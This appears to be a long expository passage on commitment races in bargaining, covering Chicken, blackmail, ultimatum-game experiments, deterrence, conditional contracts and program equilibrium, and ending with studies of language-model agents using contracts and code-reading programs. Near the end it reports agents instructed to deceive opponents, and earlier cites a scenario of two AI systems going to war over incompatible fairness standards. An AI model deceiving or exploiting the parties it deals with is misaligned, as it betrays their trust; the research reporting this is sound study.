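*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would face no real time pressure. They would have to simulate a distant agent to learn what it has committed to, and they can choose when to do that. Each can think for as long as it likes and commit to a reasonable demand before simulating the other. The only other deadline is that an agent must commit before it has done so much computing that nobody else can simulate it.

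This would remove the rush to commit but not the risk of incompatible commitments, because each side still chooses without seeing the other's choice, like Schelling's letter-writers. To limit that risk, the post relies on superintelligent agents predicting each other's demands fairly well, and on penalties that grow with the overlap between demands, so that a slight mismatch destroys only a little of the pie.

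Within days, the post's author had found two difficulties. An agent that thinks carefully about what to demand may accidentally imagine its opponent accurately, and so learn of the opponent's commitment too soon. The second, more serious difficulty was that an agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any opponent that committed without knowing about the exception. In Chicken, this agent gets −1 instead of −10 whenever it meets such an opponent. The exception also can't encourage more opponents to commit this way, since it only applies to those that didn't know about it. But if agents generally add the exception, those that commit without thinking win again.

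A commenter replied that refusing an unfair demand punishes the earlier decision to become inflexible. If inflexible agents are often calculating agents that made themselves inflexible, others will learn to suspect and refuse them all. The punishment works only if the earlier decision-maker could foresee the refusal, or if later ones learn from it. The poster at first doubted that a much simpler mind could foresee what a complex one would do, then suggested that the complex mind might follow simpler rules that the other could understand, but the exchange left the question open.

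### Whether updateless agents escape

Commitment races arise because agents treat accurate information about one another as dangerous. An updateless agent has already chosen its policy, so learning about a rival can't make it give in. One commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* therefore concluded that updatelessness should prevent these races.

Martín Soto, who wrote that post, answers that the race then takes place within the agents' priors, which may differ. Suppose two updateless drivers each begin with a 5% probability that the other will commit to going straight. Each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from staying free, so both commit and crash. Neither has miscalculated, and seeing the other car would not change what either does. A better prior would help, but Soto doubts that any agent's prior could cover enough of a complicated world, especially one full of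 other agents, to justify the agent binding itself forever.

Another commenter proposed a compromise in which agents update on what they calculate but not on what they observe. Thinking would then never put an agent at a disadvantage, so the agent would have no reason to commit before thinking. The commenter accepted that such an agent would lose some bets, like the one on a digit of pi.

Soto objected that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp and, more importantly, that the compromise is safe only if other agents adopt it too. Some may still see an advantage in committing before they calculate. Soto still thinks it very likely that almost all deliberation is safe in practice, because of the values and rules of thumb real agents would probably have.

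## Whether to punish those who commit

Committing early works in Chicken because the other driver swerves. If enough drivers refused to swerve for a rival who had thrown away the steering wheel, nobody would gain by throwing it away. But a driver who punishes a rival this way will crash, and so needs a reason to accept the crash.

### The arithmetic for both sides

Suppose committing gains an agent G compared with staying free, unless it meets a punisher, who makes it lose L instead. If r is the probability of meeting a punisher, committing pays only when

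(1 − r)G > rL,

which means that r must be below G/(G + L). Take a seller who could gain $2,000 by binding herself to a high price, but would lose $8,000 of profit if the buyer walked out in protest. She should bind herself only if fewer than one buyer in five would walk out.

In Chicken, a committed driver gains 1 if the other swerves and loses 10 in a crash. If punishers crash into committed drivers but settle with free ones, committing is better than staying free only when fewer than one driver in eleven is a punisher. The limit in the last section was slightly higher, at one in ten, because a rival who had already committed also hurt drivers who stayed free.

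Whether a driver should punish opponents who commit depends on how many the policy deters. A driver known for giving in loses 1 every time, since every opponent will commit, while a driver known for refusing loses 10 only against opponents who commit anyway. Refusing is better if fewer than one opponent in ten commits anyway. More generally, if giving in means a loss of S and punishing means a loss of C, the share who commit anyway must be below S/C.

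Punishers also protect other people. If committers can't tell who will punish them, they should stop committing once more than one driver in eleven is a punisher. The other drivers are then safe without risking a crash themselves. But each driver would prefer to leave the punishing to somebody else, so there may be too few punishers.

Punishing every commitment would be a mistake. A driver who refuses all bound travellers loses their fares, and a lender who refuses everyone willing to sign a contract has no borrowers left. Unlike the donor who pays only unbound agents, a punisher with aims of its own has reason to look at the terms and deter only commitments that leave it worse off than if the other side had stayed free, since it loses by deterring the others.

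### Why anyone would carry out the threat

Once an opponent has irrevocably committed, punishing it achieves nothing in that encounter, but the punisher's reputation can be a reason to do it if there will be later encounters. *The Commitment Races problem* grants that even an agent that cares only about consequences will refuse to give a bully its lunch money if giving in would invite more bullying. In Chicken, the payoff from crashing is 9 lower than from swerving, so crashing to build a reputation is worthwhile only if it deters more than nine later demands. Few people can count on that many, and in a single confrontation with ruinous stakes there are no later demands to deter.

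Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considered a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably see through a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody. Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. The harm threatened is at most about equal to the harm prevented, and the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

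A made-up example shows why the intention can still be right. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation another 100. If the chance of an attack is 50% without the intention to retaliate and 1% with it, the intention reduces the expected harm from 50 to 2. Kavka assumes that when so much is at stake, and the risk of doing something terrible is small, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences. On that assumption, it can be right to intend something that would be wrong to do. We usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention affects other people directly, and if it succeeds the act never happens.

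However, a rational and morally good defender has trouble forming this intention because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. Kavka's toxin puzzle, published five years later, involves the same difficulty. The defender's remaining option is to become a different sort of agent, such as one that values revenge above innocent lives. Kavka concludes that it could be right for a good person to try to corrupt himself, and wrong for an already vengeful person to reform.

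The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity makes no sense, because someone who acts justifiably keeps their integrity. Kavka replies that people can also lose their virtue by starting a process that later changes them, and that starting it may be justified.

Kavka lists three kinds of "retaliation-agent" to which a defender can hand the decision: people known to be eager to punish the offence, machines programmed to retaliate, and the defender's own altered future self. All are commitments with the usual drawbacks. An automatic device, for instance, would also retaliate after a false alarm. Kavka accepts that real cases of this kind are rare because bluffing is usually promising, but points out that a defender can bluff while also trying to acquire the intention to retaliate.

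Punishing a commitment is rarely this serious. Someone who walks away from a stingy offer harms no innocent people and may lose only a few dollars. Ordinary anger often makes the threat to walk away credible, so the person doesn't need to build a machine to carry it out or deliberately corrupt their own character.

### The baron and the countess

A policy of punishing commitments is itself a commitment, so others can try to punish it. Stuart Armstrong illustrated the problem with a story based on a model of Yudkowsky's. A baron has had an affair with a countess and considers blackmailing her. If he reveals the affair, each of them loses 100. If she pays him, she loses 10 and he gains 10. He can commit to any of four tactics before she chooses whether to pay.

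| The baron's tactic | The countess's best reply | Baron's payoff | Countess's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Never reveal | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |

The baron picks the first tactic. He loses nothing by making the threat, because she pays and he never has to carry it out. He could even threaten to do something far worse for himself, as long as he could bind himself to do it.

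The result depends on an asymmetry in how the two reason. The baron considers how the countess would respond to each of his tactics, whereas she takes his tactic as fixed and chooses her best response. Yudkowsky calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the agent. If the countess had it instead, she would settle on never paying, and a baron who took that as fixed would keep quiet. They can't both have it, because each would have to hold the other's policy fixed while the other was adjusting it.

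As in other commitment races, whose commitment counts as first depends on what each side knew. If the countess has sworn never to pay but the baron doesn't know this when he binds himself, he makes the threat, and she must break her oath or lose 100. If commitments are always public and each side respects those it has seen, his threat means that she hadn't committed in time.

An updateless countess refuses blackmail even if she hasn't sworn to, and a baron who can predict this gains nothing by threatening her. But the baron may be updateless too, and may have chosen blackmail as his best policy. Each then has the same reason to ignore the other's policy, so something else has to settle which of them yields, such as an agreement among many potential victims to refuse together.

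The countess's brother, an archduke, could also help her by announcing that he will shoot the baron if the baron blackmails her or reveals the affair. If the baron takes this as fixed, he stays silent. But the baron might have bound himself to reveal everything if anybody tried to stop him, and the archduke must be willing to commit murder over a matter of 10. Adding another punisher to deal with the baron's commitment raises the same problems. In practice, the regress stops when someone can punish easily and has little to fear in return, as is usually true of a court that enforces a law against blackmail.

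Punishing every commitment can make the problem worse. Suppose two drivers each adopt the policy "go straight against anyone who has committed". That policy is itself a commitment, so it requires each driver to go straight against the other, although neither has demanded anything. A better rule is to go straight only against a driver who would have gone straight whatever the other driver did. Two drivers with that rule settle peacefully, and both still crash into anyone who throws out the steering wheel.

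### Giving in, refusing and refusing sometimes

In the ultimatum game, a simple version of this choice, a proposer offers a responder part of $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. The offer works like a commitment because the proposer cannot improve it.

According to *Ultimatum Game*, a reference page on decision theory, a responder who follows causal decision theory accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers $1. A responder known to reject anything below $9 would get $9 from a proposer who took that policy as given. If each player tries to exploit the other's predictability, they are in a commitment race again.

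Refusing every offer below a fair share, say $5, protects the responder from exploitation, but it makes no allowance for honest disagreement about what is fair. If the proposer sincerely thinks $4.99 is fair and offers it, both get nothing.

Yudkowsky's solution is to refuse some of the time. A responder who is offered x, where x is less than $5, accepts with a probability just below

5/(10 − x).

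If the proposer demands $6 and offers $4, the responder accepts slightly less than five times in six. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 and would have done better to offer an equal split. With an acceptance rate of 83%, for example, the proposer expects $4.98 and the responder $3.32. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes Yudkowsky's reason for not punishing more severely, which is that the unfair offer could be an honest mistake.

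To compare the three policies, suppose some proposers demand $6 whatever they know about the responder, and the rest predict the responder's policy and make the offer that earns them the most. A responder who always gives in gets $4 from the stubborn proposers and $1 from the rest. One who always refuses unfair offers gets nothing from the stubborn proposers and $5 from the rest. One who sometimes refuses them gets about $3.33 from the stubborn proposers and $5 from the rest.

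| Share of stubborn proposers | Always give in | Always refuse | Refuse sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 20% | $1.60 | $4.00 | $4.67 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $2.50 | $4.17 |
| 90% | $3.70 | $0.50 | $3.50 |

In this comparison, sometimes refusing does at least as well as always refusing, and does better if any proposers are stubborn. Giving in is the best policy only when more than six in seven proposers are stubborn, because so few can then be deterred.

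The same method works in Chicken. A driver who meets a committed rival swerves slightly less than ten times in eleven, so the rival expects slightly less than the 0 it would have got by settling. The driver expects about −1.8 in such an encounter, compared with −1 for always swerving and −10 for never swerving. If the crash is ten times worse, the driver needs to refuse to swerve only about one time in a hundred, but still expects to lose about 2. The method works only if the rival knows about the policy and the driver can stick to a random choice that sometimes causes a crash.

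The margin below $5 has to be larger if other responders are more likely to accept low offers. In an example from *Ultimatum Game*, most responders accept an offer of $3 70% of the time, so the proposer expects $4.90 from them. If a few responders accept it 90% of the time, the proposer expects $6.30 from those few. If they make up more than one in fourteen responders, a proposer who can't tell the two groups apart does better by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5.

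Whoever responds to a commitment also has to decide what counts as an opponent. *Ultimatum Game* considers a robot built to reject any offer below $9 and advises proposers to give it $9 no more than 55% of the time. If proposers always gave in, people would build such robots or turn themselves into them. By contrast, a farmer has no reason to reject a poor field's harvest as an unfair split. Nobody designed the field to exploit farmers, and refusing its harvest won't improve the next one. People who make commitments therefore have a reason to disguise them as facts of nature, for example by sending a clerk who has no authority to bargain.

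Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* suggests that someone known for refusing an offer of $4 with a probability of 17% has a reputation for following a systematic decision theory. On that view, the refusals are part of a rational policy, not a useful kind of irrationality. The policy creates good incentives, but nobody had derived it from the axioms of a decision theory when *Ultimatum Game* was written. It also takes the fair share as given, so the protection it offers depends on how accurately that share is estimated.

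### What people refuse

People also refuse unfair offers, and they do so more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires. The table compares acceptance rates under the rule with those that *Ultimatum Game* reports from one paper. The proposer's average return is calculated from those rates.

| Offer | Yudkowsky's rule accepts just under | People accepted | Proposer's average return from people |
|---|---|---|---|
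| $5 | always | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

Against these responders, a proposer loses only 6 cents by offering $4 instead of $5, but $1.65 by offering $3. For offers of $3 and $2, the proposer's average return is close to the amount offered, as if responders were giving proposers roughly what they had been offered. *Ultimatum Game* suggests that punishing low offers this severely may make sense if some other responders are easy to exploit.

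Responders are much more likely to accept $2 when they know the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. *Ultimatum Game* takes this finding from a 2003 study by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher. People seem to punish a proposer for choosing bad terms when better ones were available. A dislike of unequal outcomes alone can't explain the finding, since the responder gets the same $2 either way.

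In these experiments, responders punished proposers only for the terms they offered. Every proposer made a final offer, because the rules required one, and responders rarely rejected an offer of half. The experiments don't show how people would treat a proposer who had deliberately made it impossible to offer more than $2. Responders might excuse this proposer, as they excused those limited by the rules, or they might blame the proposer for creating the limit.

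### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Punishment is meant to deter people from asking for too much. It fails to do this when someone sincerely believes their demand is fair. Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which go to war because they rely on different bargaining solutions, have this problem. In the $100 example from the last section, the first party claims $66.67 and the second claims $50. If each refuses anything less, both get nothing.

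Refusing only some of the time limits the loss. If the first party demands $66.67, the second accepts slightly less than three times in four, which holds the first party's expected return just below $50. The second party expects about $25. If the second party instead demands $50, the first accepts slightly less than two times in three, because by its standard the second is entitled to only $33.33. Each then expects about $33. On average, between a quarter and a third of the money is still lost, rather than all of it.

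These losses would continue as long as the parties kept different standards. They could look for a compromise, but a party that becomes more lenient whenever others refuse its offers gives the others a reason to keep refusing. Each party has to distinguish evidence that its standard was mistaken from evidence that the other side is stubborn.

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes an earlier version of the idea, which does not need random refusals. Two players who can read each other's programs play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Over the four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

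Suppose the opponent will cooperate only if it may defect in one round without reprisal. That would give the first player 9 and the opponent 14. Taking 9 is better than falling back on 8, but if the first player is known to accept such deals, opponents will never offer it anything better. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept less than a fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. If 12 each is fair, the first player should reject this deal but could accept one that gives it 10 and the opponent 11. The opponent then gains nothing by distorting its idea of fairness, and both do better than if they had fought.

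In the comments, Armstrong suggested instead giving each side the amount the other considers fair for it. Suppose the opponent sincerely thinks a fair result is 10.5 for the first player and 13 for itself. The first player would then get 10.5 and the opponent 12, so both would do better than with 10 and 11.

One commenter objected that the opponent would get 12 no matter how little it left the first player, so a spiteful or careless opponent could badly hurt the first player without losing anything. Yudkowsky's version adds a small penalty for each step away from fairness, which gives even a spiteful opponent a reason to be moderate. The commenter thought the penalty could shrink towards zero as agents came to trust one another's reasoning, so that the result would approach Armstrong's.

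Yudkowsky worried about populations in which a few agents accept exploitative terms. If an agent loses nothing by demanding such terms from everyone else, it has a reason to adopt the greedier standard. When two agents that have adopted it meet, they destroy most of the value they could have shared. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalised the approach to games with more players, giving each player its own "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

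### Firms that lead and rivals that retaliate

*To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) reports the quantity-setting experiments mentioned in the last section, which offer a closer test of how people treat commitments. The sessions took place in Berlin in November 1998 with 70 students. Each student played a firm and faced a randomly chosen rival in every round. A firm could commit to a quantity early, without knowing whether its rival was doing the same, or wait and see what the rival had done.

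If one firm commits to producing 12 units, its rival's best reply is to produce 6. The first firm then earns 72 and the rival earns 36. If both produce 8, each earns 64. The theory that the experiment tested predicts that one firm will commit to 12 and the other will wait and produce 6.

In three sessions where students playing firms could choose any whole number from 3 to 15, the predicted pair of quantities appeared in only 24 of 445 markets. Firms committed early in 61% of decisions, but fewer than one in ten of those commitments was to 12. Firms that committed to 12 earned 32.5 on average, compared with 59.4 for those that committed to 8 and 53.5 for those that waited. Some of the loss came from clashes between two committed firms rather than from punishment.

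Four shorter sessions allowed only 6, 8 or 12 units, and their results separate the two causes. The table covers the 94 cases in which one firm committed and the other waited.

| The leader committed to | Follower produced 6 | Follower produced 8 | Follower produced 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 41 | 1 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 3 |

A follower who answers the leader's 12 with 8 earns 32 instead of 36 and cuts the leader's profit from 72 to 48. If the follower answers with 12, both earn nothing. Followers gave one of these replies to 17 of the 27 leaders who committed to 12, but only one of the 45 leaders who committed to 8 received a reply of 12.

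Each firm earns 64 when both produce 8. A leader who commits to 12 instead gains 8 if the follower yields and loses 16 if the follower produces 8. By the inequality above, committing to 12 pays only if fewer than one follower in three retaliates, even if none retaliates in the harshest way. In these sessions, almost two in three retaliated.

Followers were therefore punishing the terms of the commitment, since they accepted a commitment to an equal share and resisted one to a larger share. But the leader's choice to lead also seems to have mattered. In a companion experiment, published as *Stackelberg beats Cournot*, the experimenters assigned the roles of leader and follower. Huck and colleagues found that followers punished greedy leaders harder, and rewarded restrained ones more, when the leaders had volunteered. Volunteer leaders were also more cautious, producing an average of 9.2 units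 versus 10.2 for assigned leaders.

Experience did not make followers more submissive. In the sessions with three quantities, 6 of 12 followers retaliated against a commitment to 12 in the first five rounds and 11 of 15 in the last five. In the second half of the longer sessions, followers tended to answer larger quantities with larger ones, although the best reply to a larger quantity there is a smaller one. One student committed to 12 in half of all rounds, then gave up and produced 8 for the last ten. Another, who nearly always waited, copied the leader's quantity in every round but one.

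Because students were matched with random rivals, a follower who retaliated was unlikely to benefit personally. Retaliation mainly made leaders more careful with the followers they met later. Huck and colleagues attribute it to a dislike of being worse off than the other player, which gives followers the motive they need to punish.

Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) offer a different explanation, a model in which players reason only a few steps ahead and make mistakes. They report that the model accounts for the most important features of the data. It could explain why so few firms claimed the leader's quantity. Some of the apparent punishment may also have been error, since a follower who answers 12 with 8 loses only 4. The trend is harder to explain by error, because errors should become less common with practice and these replies became more common.

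People may also fail to commit because they don't see the advantage. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, had pairs of students in Copenhagen divide 100 points. The players made demands in turn, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. In one version, with 72 of the 254 participants, the second player could first commit to not seeing the first player's demand, and the first player learned of this. A second player who sees the demand can do no better than take whatever is left, so the first player can demand nearly everything. If the second player can't see it, an equal split is the natural result.

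The second players learned to avoid the information, but only after many of the fifteen rounds. In versions where looking was the better choice, players learned to look much sooner. Poulsen points out that fear of retaliation shouldn't have discouraged players from committing by not looking, because this commitment leads only to an equal division. More likely, they were slow to commit because they were used to treating information as always useful. A low rate of commitment is therefore weak evidence that people expect punishment.

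### A strike offer and a ransom demand

American labour law has penalised a company for committing to an offer. In its 1960 negotiations with the International Union of Electrical Workers, General Electric presented what it called a firm, fair offer and told its employees in a large publicity campaign that it would not improve the offer under pressure. In 1964 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the company had bargained in bad faith, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 1969.

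The court objected to the combination of take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with such a public show of firmness that the company could no longer change its position. Schelling's house buyer binds himself in much the same way. The court did not find the offer too low, and it left employers free to open with their best offer and did not require them to make concessions.

The labour board was well placed to stop the regress of punishers, because General Electric had no leverage over it. But its ruling was less effective as a deterrent, because it only ordered the company to bargain in good faith, and the appeal ended nine years after the negotiations. A firm that expects to save a lot on wages and to face only such an order much later has a large G and a small L.

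Governments that refuse concessions to kidnappers also punish the commitment, whatever its terms. They reject a small ransom as firmly as a large one, hoping to make kidnapping their citizens pointless. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. Using data for 2001 to 2013, Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler reported in 2016 that kidnappings rose by 64% to 87% when terrorists won concessions, depending on the group of countries. Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation concluded in 2018 that there was little evidence that the American no-concessions policy had deterred kidnappings of Americans.

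Both findings could be true. Paying may encourage kidnappers in general even if one country's refusal does little to protect its own citizens. Kidnappers may seize whoever is within reach without checking the victim's nationality, may want publicity more than money, or may expect a family or employer to pay when the government won't. All of these raise the share of opponents whom the policy doesn't deter, and refusing is worthwhile only if that share is below S/C. The government also doesn't bear most of C, because the hostage is the one who dies if the kidnappers carry out their threat. This may make the policy easier for a government to keep than for the hostage's family.

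## Choosing the form of a commitment

A commitment that fixes one action in every circumstance stops an agent from using what it learns later, can conflict with a rival's commitment, and makes the agent easy to punish. The agent can avoid some of these problems by binding itself less strictly, or by making its commitment depend on what the other side does.

### Ruling out some actions

A partial commitment removes some actions and leaves the agent free to choose among the rest. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) gives the example of a fishing company that sends out a certain number of boats. Rivals can count the boats, so they know the most the company can catch but not how much it will catch.

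With the two quantity-setting firms that sell at a price of 12 minus their total output, a leader bound to produce at least 6 earns 18, the same as one bound to produce exactly 6. The follower responds by producing 3. The leader would then prefer to produce less than 6, so it produces the minimum it is allowed, which is 6.

The looser commitment is better when demand is uncertain. Suppose the price equals a demand level minus total output, and the demand level is equally likely to be 12 or 24. Both firms learn the level after the leader commits but before they produce.

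| Leader's commitment | Profit if demand is low | Profit if demand is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 64 | 40 |
| Exactly 6 | 18 | 54 | 36 |
| Exactly 9 (the best fixed amount) | 13.5 | 67.5 | 40.5 |
| At least 6 | 18 | 64 | 41 |

If demand is high, both firms want to produce 8, so the minimum makes no difference. If demand is low, the minimum works as well as a full commitment.

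Bizzotto and colleagues study a leader that commits by choosing from a menu of options, each of which limits it to a set of actions, such as a range of quantities. They prove that if the options divide all the leader's actions into intervals without gaps or overlaps, the leader gets at least the payoff of its worst equilibrium without commitment. The theorem assumes that the leader's payoff has a single peak for any given action by the follower. The reason is simple when there is only one equilibrium without commitment. One interval contains the leader's action in that equilibrium, and choosing that interval leads to the same outcome.

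The guarantee can fail if an option has a gap in it. In one of their examples, costs per unit fall as output rises, and a firm that cannot commit produces 455 and earns 124 (multiplying quantities and profits by 1,000). The leader must publicly choose between producing from 125 to 333 and producing some amount outside that range. If it chooses "outside", the follower may expect it to produce 125 and respond by producing 729. The leader's best reply would be about 226, but it has ruled that out, and 125 is the best amount left. It therefore produces 125, as the follower expected, and earns only 24. To avoid this, the leader may choose the middle range and produce 333, which earns 81. It would be sure of 124 if it could also decline to rule anything out, so an agent offered a set of partial commitments should check that it can also choose none of them.

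### Making the commitment depend on the other side

Partial commitments can still conflict, because neither side's commitment responds to the other's. A conditional commitment does respond, which also makes it more effective for coercion. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) uses a game in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column, with the row player's payoff listed first.

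| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitments, the row player plays top, the column player plays left, and each gets 2. Neither can do better by committing to a single action. But the column player can commit to "right if you play top, left if you play bottom". The row player then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so it plays bottom, and the column player gets 3.

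Two conditional commitments can contradict each other. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's, which no pair of prices can satisfy. Harrenstein and colleagues avoid this by having the players commit in a fixed order. Kalai and colleagues instead make each commitment respond to the other commitment rather than to the action it produces. Each shop's advertisement would then have to name a definite price for every advertisement its rival might place.

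Their example is a divorce with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that spouse gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each can act alone or hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. The table gives one spouse's payoff.

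| This spouse's choice | Other hires a flexible lawyer | Other is aggressive, with or without a lawyer | Other cooperates without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a flexible lawyer | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Be aggressive, with or without a lawyer | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate without a lawyer | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer dominates the other choices against the opponent's strategies in the table, so committing is never worse than staying free here. That would change if the other spouse could hire a punisher, a lawyer who cooperates with anyone unrepresented and is aggressive towards anyone who has a lawyer. Against a punisher, a spouse with a flexible lawyer gets 1, while an aggressive spouse without a lawyer gets 3.

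Computer programs can replace the lawyers. In Tennenholtz's 2004 model of program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes the simplest solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they get 2 each. If only one does, it defects, and the other player gets at most 1.

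This program is brittle because it defects against a copy of itself that contains one extra space. Checking whether two programs behave alike would not solve this, since no algorithm can do that for all programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes an alternative called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate if they can search for long enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. According to the theorem, a system that can prove "if s is provable, then s is true" can also prove s. Let s be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If s is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and s is true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove s, and both programs find the proof they need.

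### Too many possible agreements

Kalai and colleagues prove that conditional commitments can support almost any agreement. For every finite two-player game, there is a set of voluntary commitment devices that can produce, in equilibrium, any pair of average payoffs the players could reach together, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other can force on them. In the divorce, that lowest payoff is 1.

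In the proof, each player submits a contract naming a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action.

1. If the contracts match, the devices add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part, and use it to draw an outcome from the lottery. If one player picks a number at random, the fraction is random whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw.
2. If the contracts differ, both players take their fallback actions. Each chooses this action, at random if necessary, to hold the other to the floor. Submitting a different contract therefore gains nothing.
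3. A special symbol lets a player decline to commit and simply play the original game.

The spouses could both sign a contract to cooperate, which gives each of them 2. They could also both sign a contract under which a coin toss decides whether both cooperate or only the second does. That gives the first spouse 2.5 on average and the second 1. This is also an equilibrium, because the second spouse would get no more by refusing to sign. The same contract with the roles reversed is an equilibrium, and so is mutual aggression. If each spouse signs the contract that favours them, the contracts don't match and each gets 1.

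The commitment devices have turned a dilemma about whether to cooperate into a dispute over the terms, and each side again has a reason to commit first to a contract that favours itself. Kalai and colleagues accept that their equilibria need a high degree of coordination, and think that talking beforehand will often provide it. Talking makes it easier for the parties to settle on the same contract, but it doesn't determine which side's preferred contract they will sign.

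An agreement may also harm people outside it. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that when competing sellers all promise to match each other's prices, charging the monopoly price can become a dominant strategy for each of them.

### AI agents with contracts and programs

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents would use such devices. They had six language models from 2024 and 2025 play four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a small traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. They told each agent to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

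In one version, agents could hand their decision to a mediator with a publicly known plan, such as "cooperate if everyone delegates, otherwise defect". In another, they could agree on a contract that attached payments to actions. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the more successful models became more common.

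| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a device, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, so the devices mattered. Tewolde and colleagues ran each match-up only three times, so the result for any single pairing is less reliable than the averages.

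Some models benefited more from the contracts than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. The set-up also made choosing a contract much easier, because each agent proposed one, the agents voted, and the experimenters used only the winner. Agents that had to find matching contracts on their own might do much worse.

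Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested programs that read each other's code. Agents running the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game. They then saw the results and rewrote their programs, for ten generations in all. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

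The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. In simulations where successful types spread, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while plain payoff maximisers took over the coin game. These results are weak evidence for program equilibrium because the programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first generation and much less afterwards, when they relied on the history of play. Ordinary reciprocity could explain much of the cooperation.

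A conditional commitment also depends on reading the other side's commitment correctly. In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models to predict from a program's code whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time.

### Revealing a secret only to a committed partner

Even a well-chosen contract may fail if one side has private information. Di Giovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. One country makes an offer without knowing whether the other is strong or weak.

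Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. The second country has a 25% chance of being strong. It would win a war 80% of the time if strong and 40% of the time if weak, so fighting is worth 70 or 30 to it. If the first country offers 30, a weak opponent accepts and a strong one fights, which gives the first country 55 on average. Offering 70 avoids war but leaves the first country with 30. It therefore offers 30, and war breaks out one time in four.

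A strong country could prevent this by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn where its defences are weak. If it would lose 30 in a surprise attack there, it would rather get 70 by fighting than accept an offer of 70 and then be attacked.

Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this with a device that reveals the information only to a partner with a matching device. The first country's device could guarantee 80 to a strong opponent and 30 to a weak one, and rule out a surprise attack. A strong country then gets 80 instead of 70, and the first country gets 20 instead of 10 when facing it. Their theorem covers every achievable outcome that gives each player, whatever its private information, at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

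The inspection has to be reliable, because if the second country could just claim to be strong, it would also do so when weak. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that, without verifiable disclosure, conditional commitments can achieve only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying about what they know. Di Giovanni and Clifton present their own result as an upper limit on cooperation, because it requires each side to verify both the other's secret and the other's device.

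### Commitments that take effect after a delay

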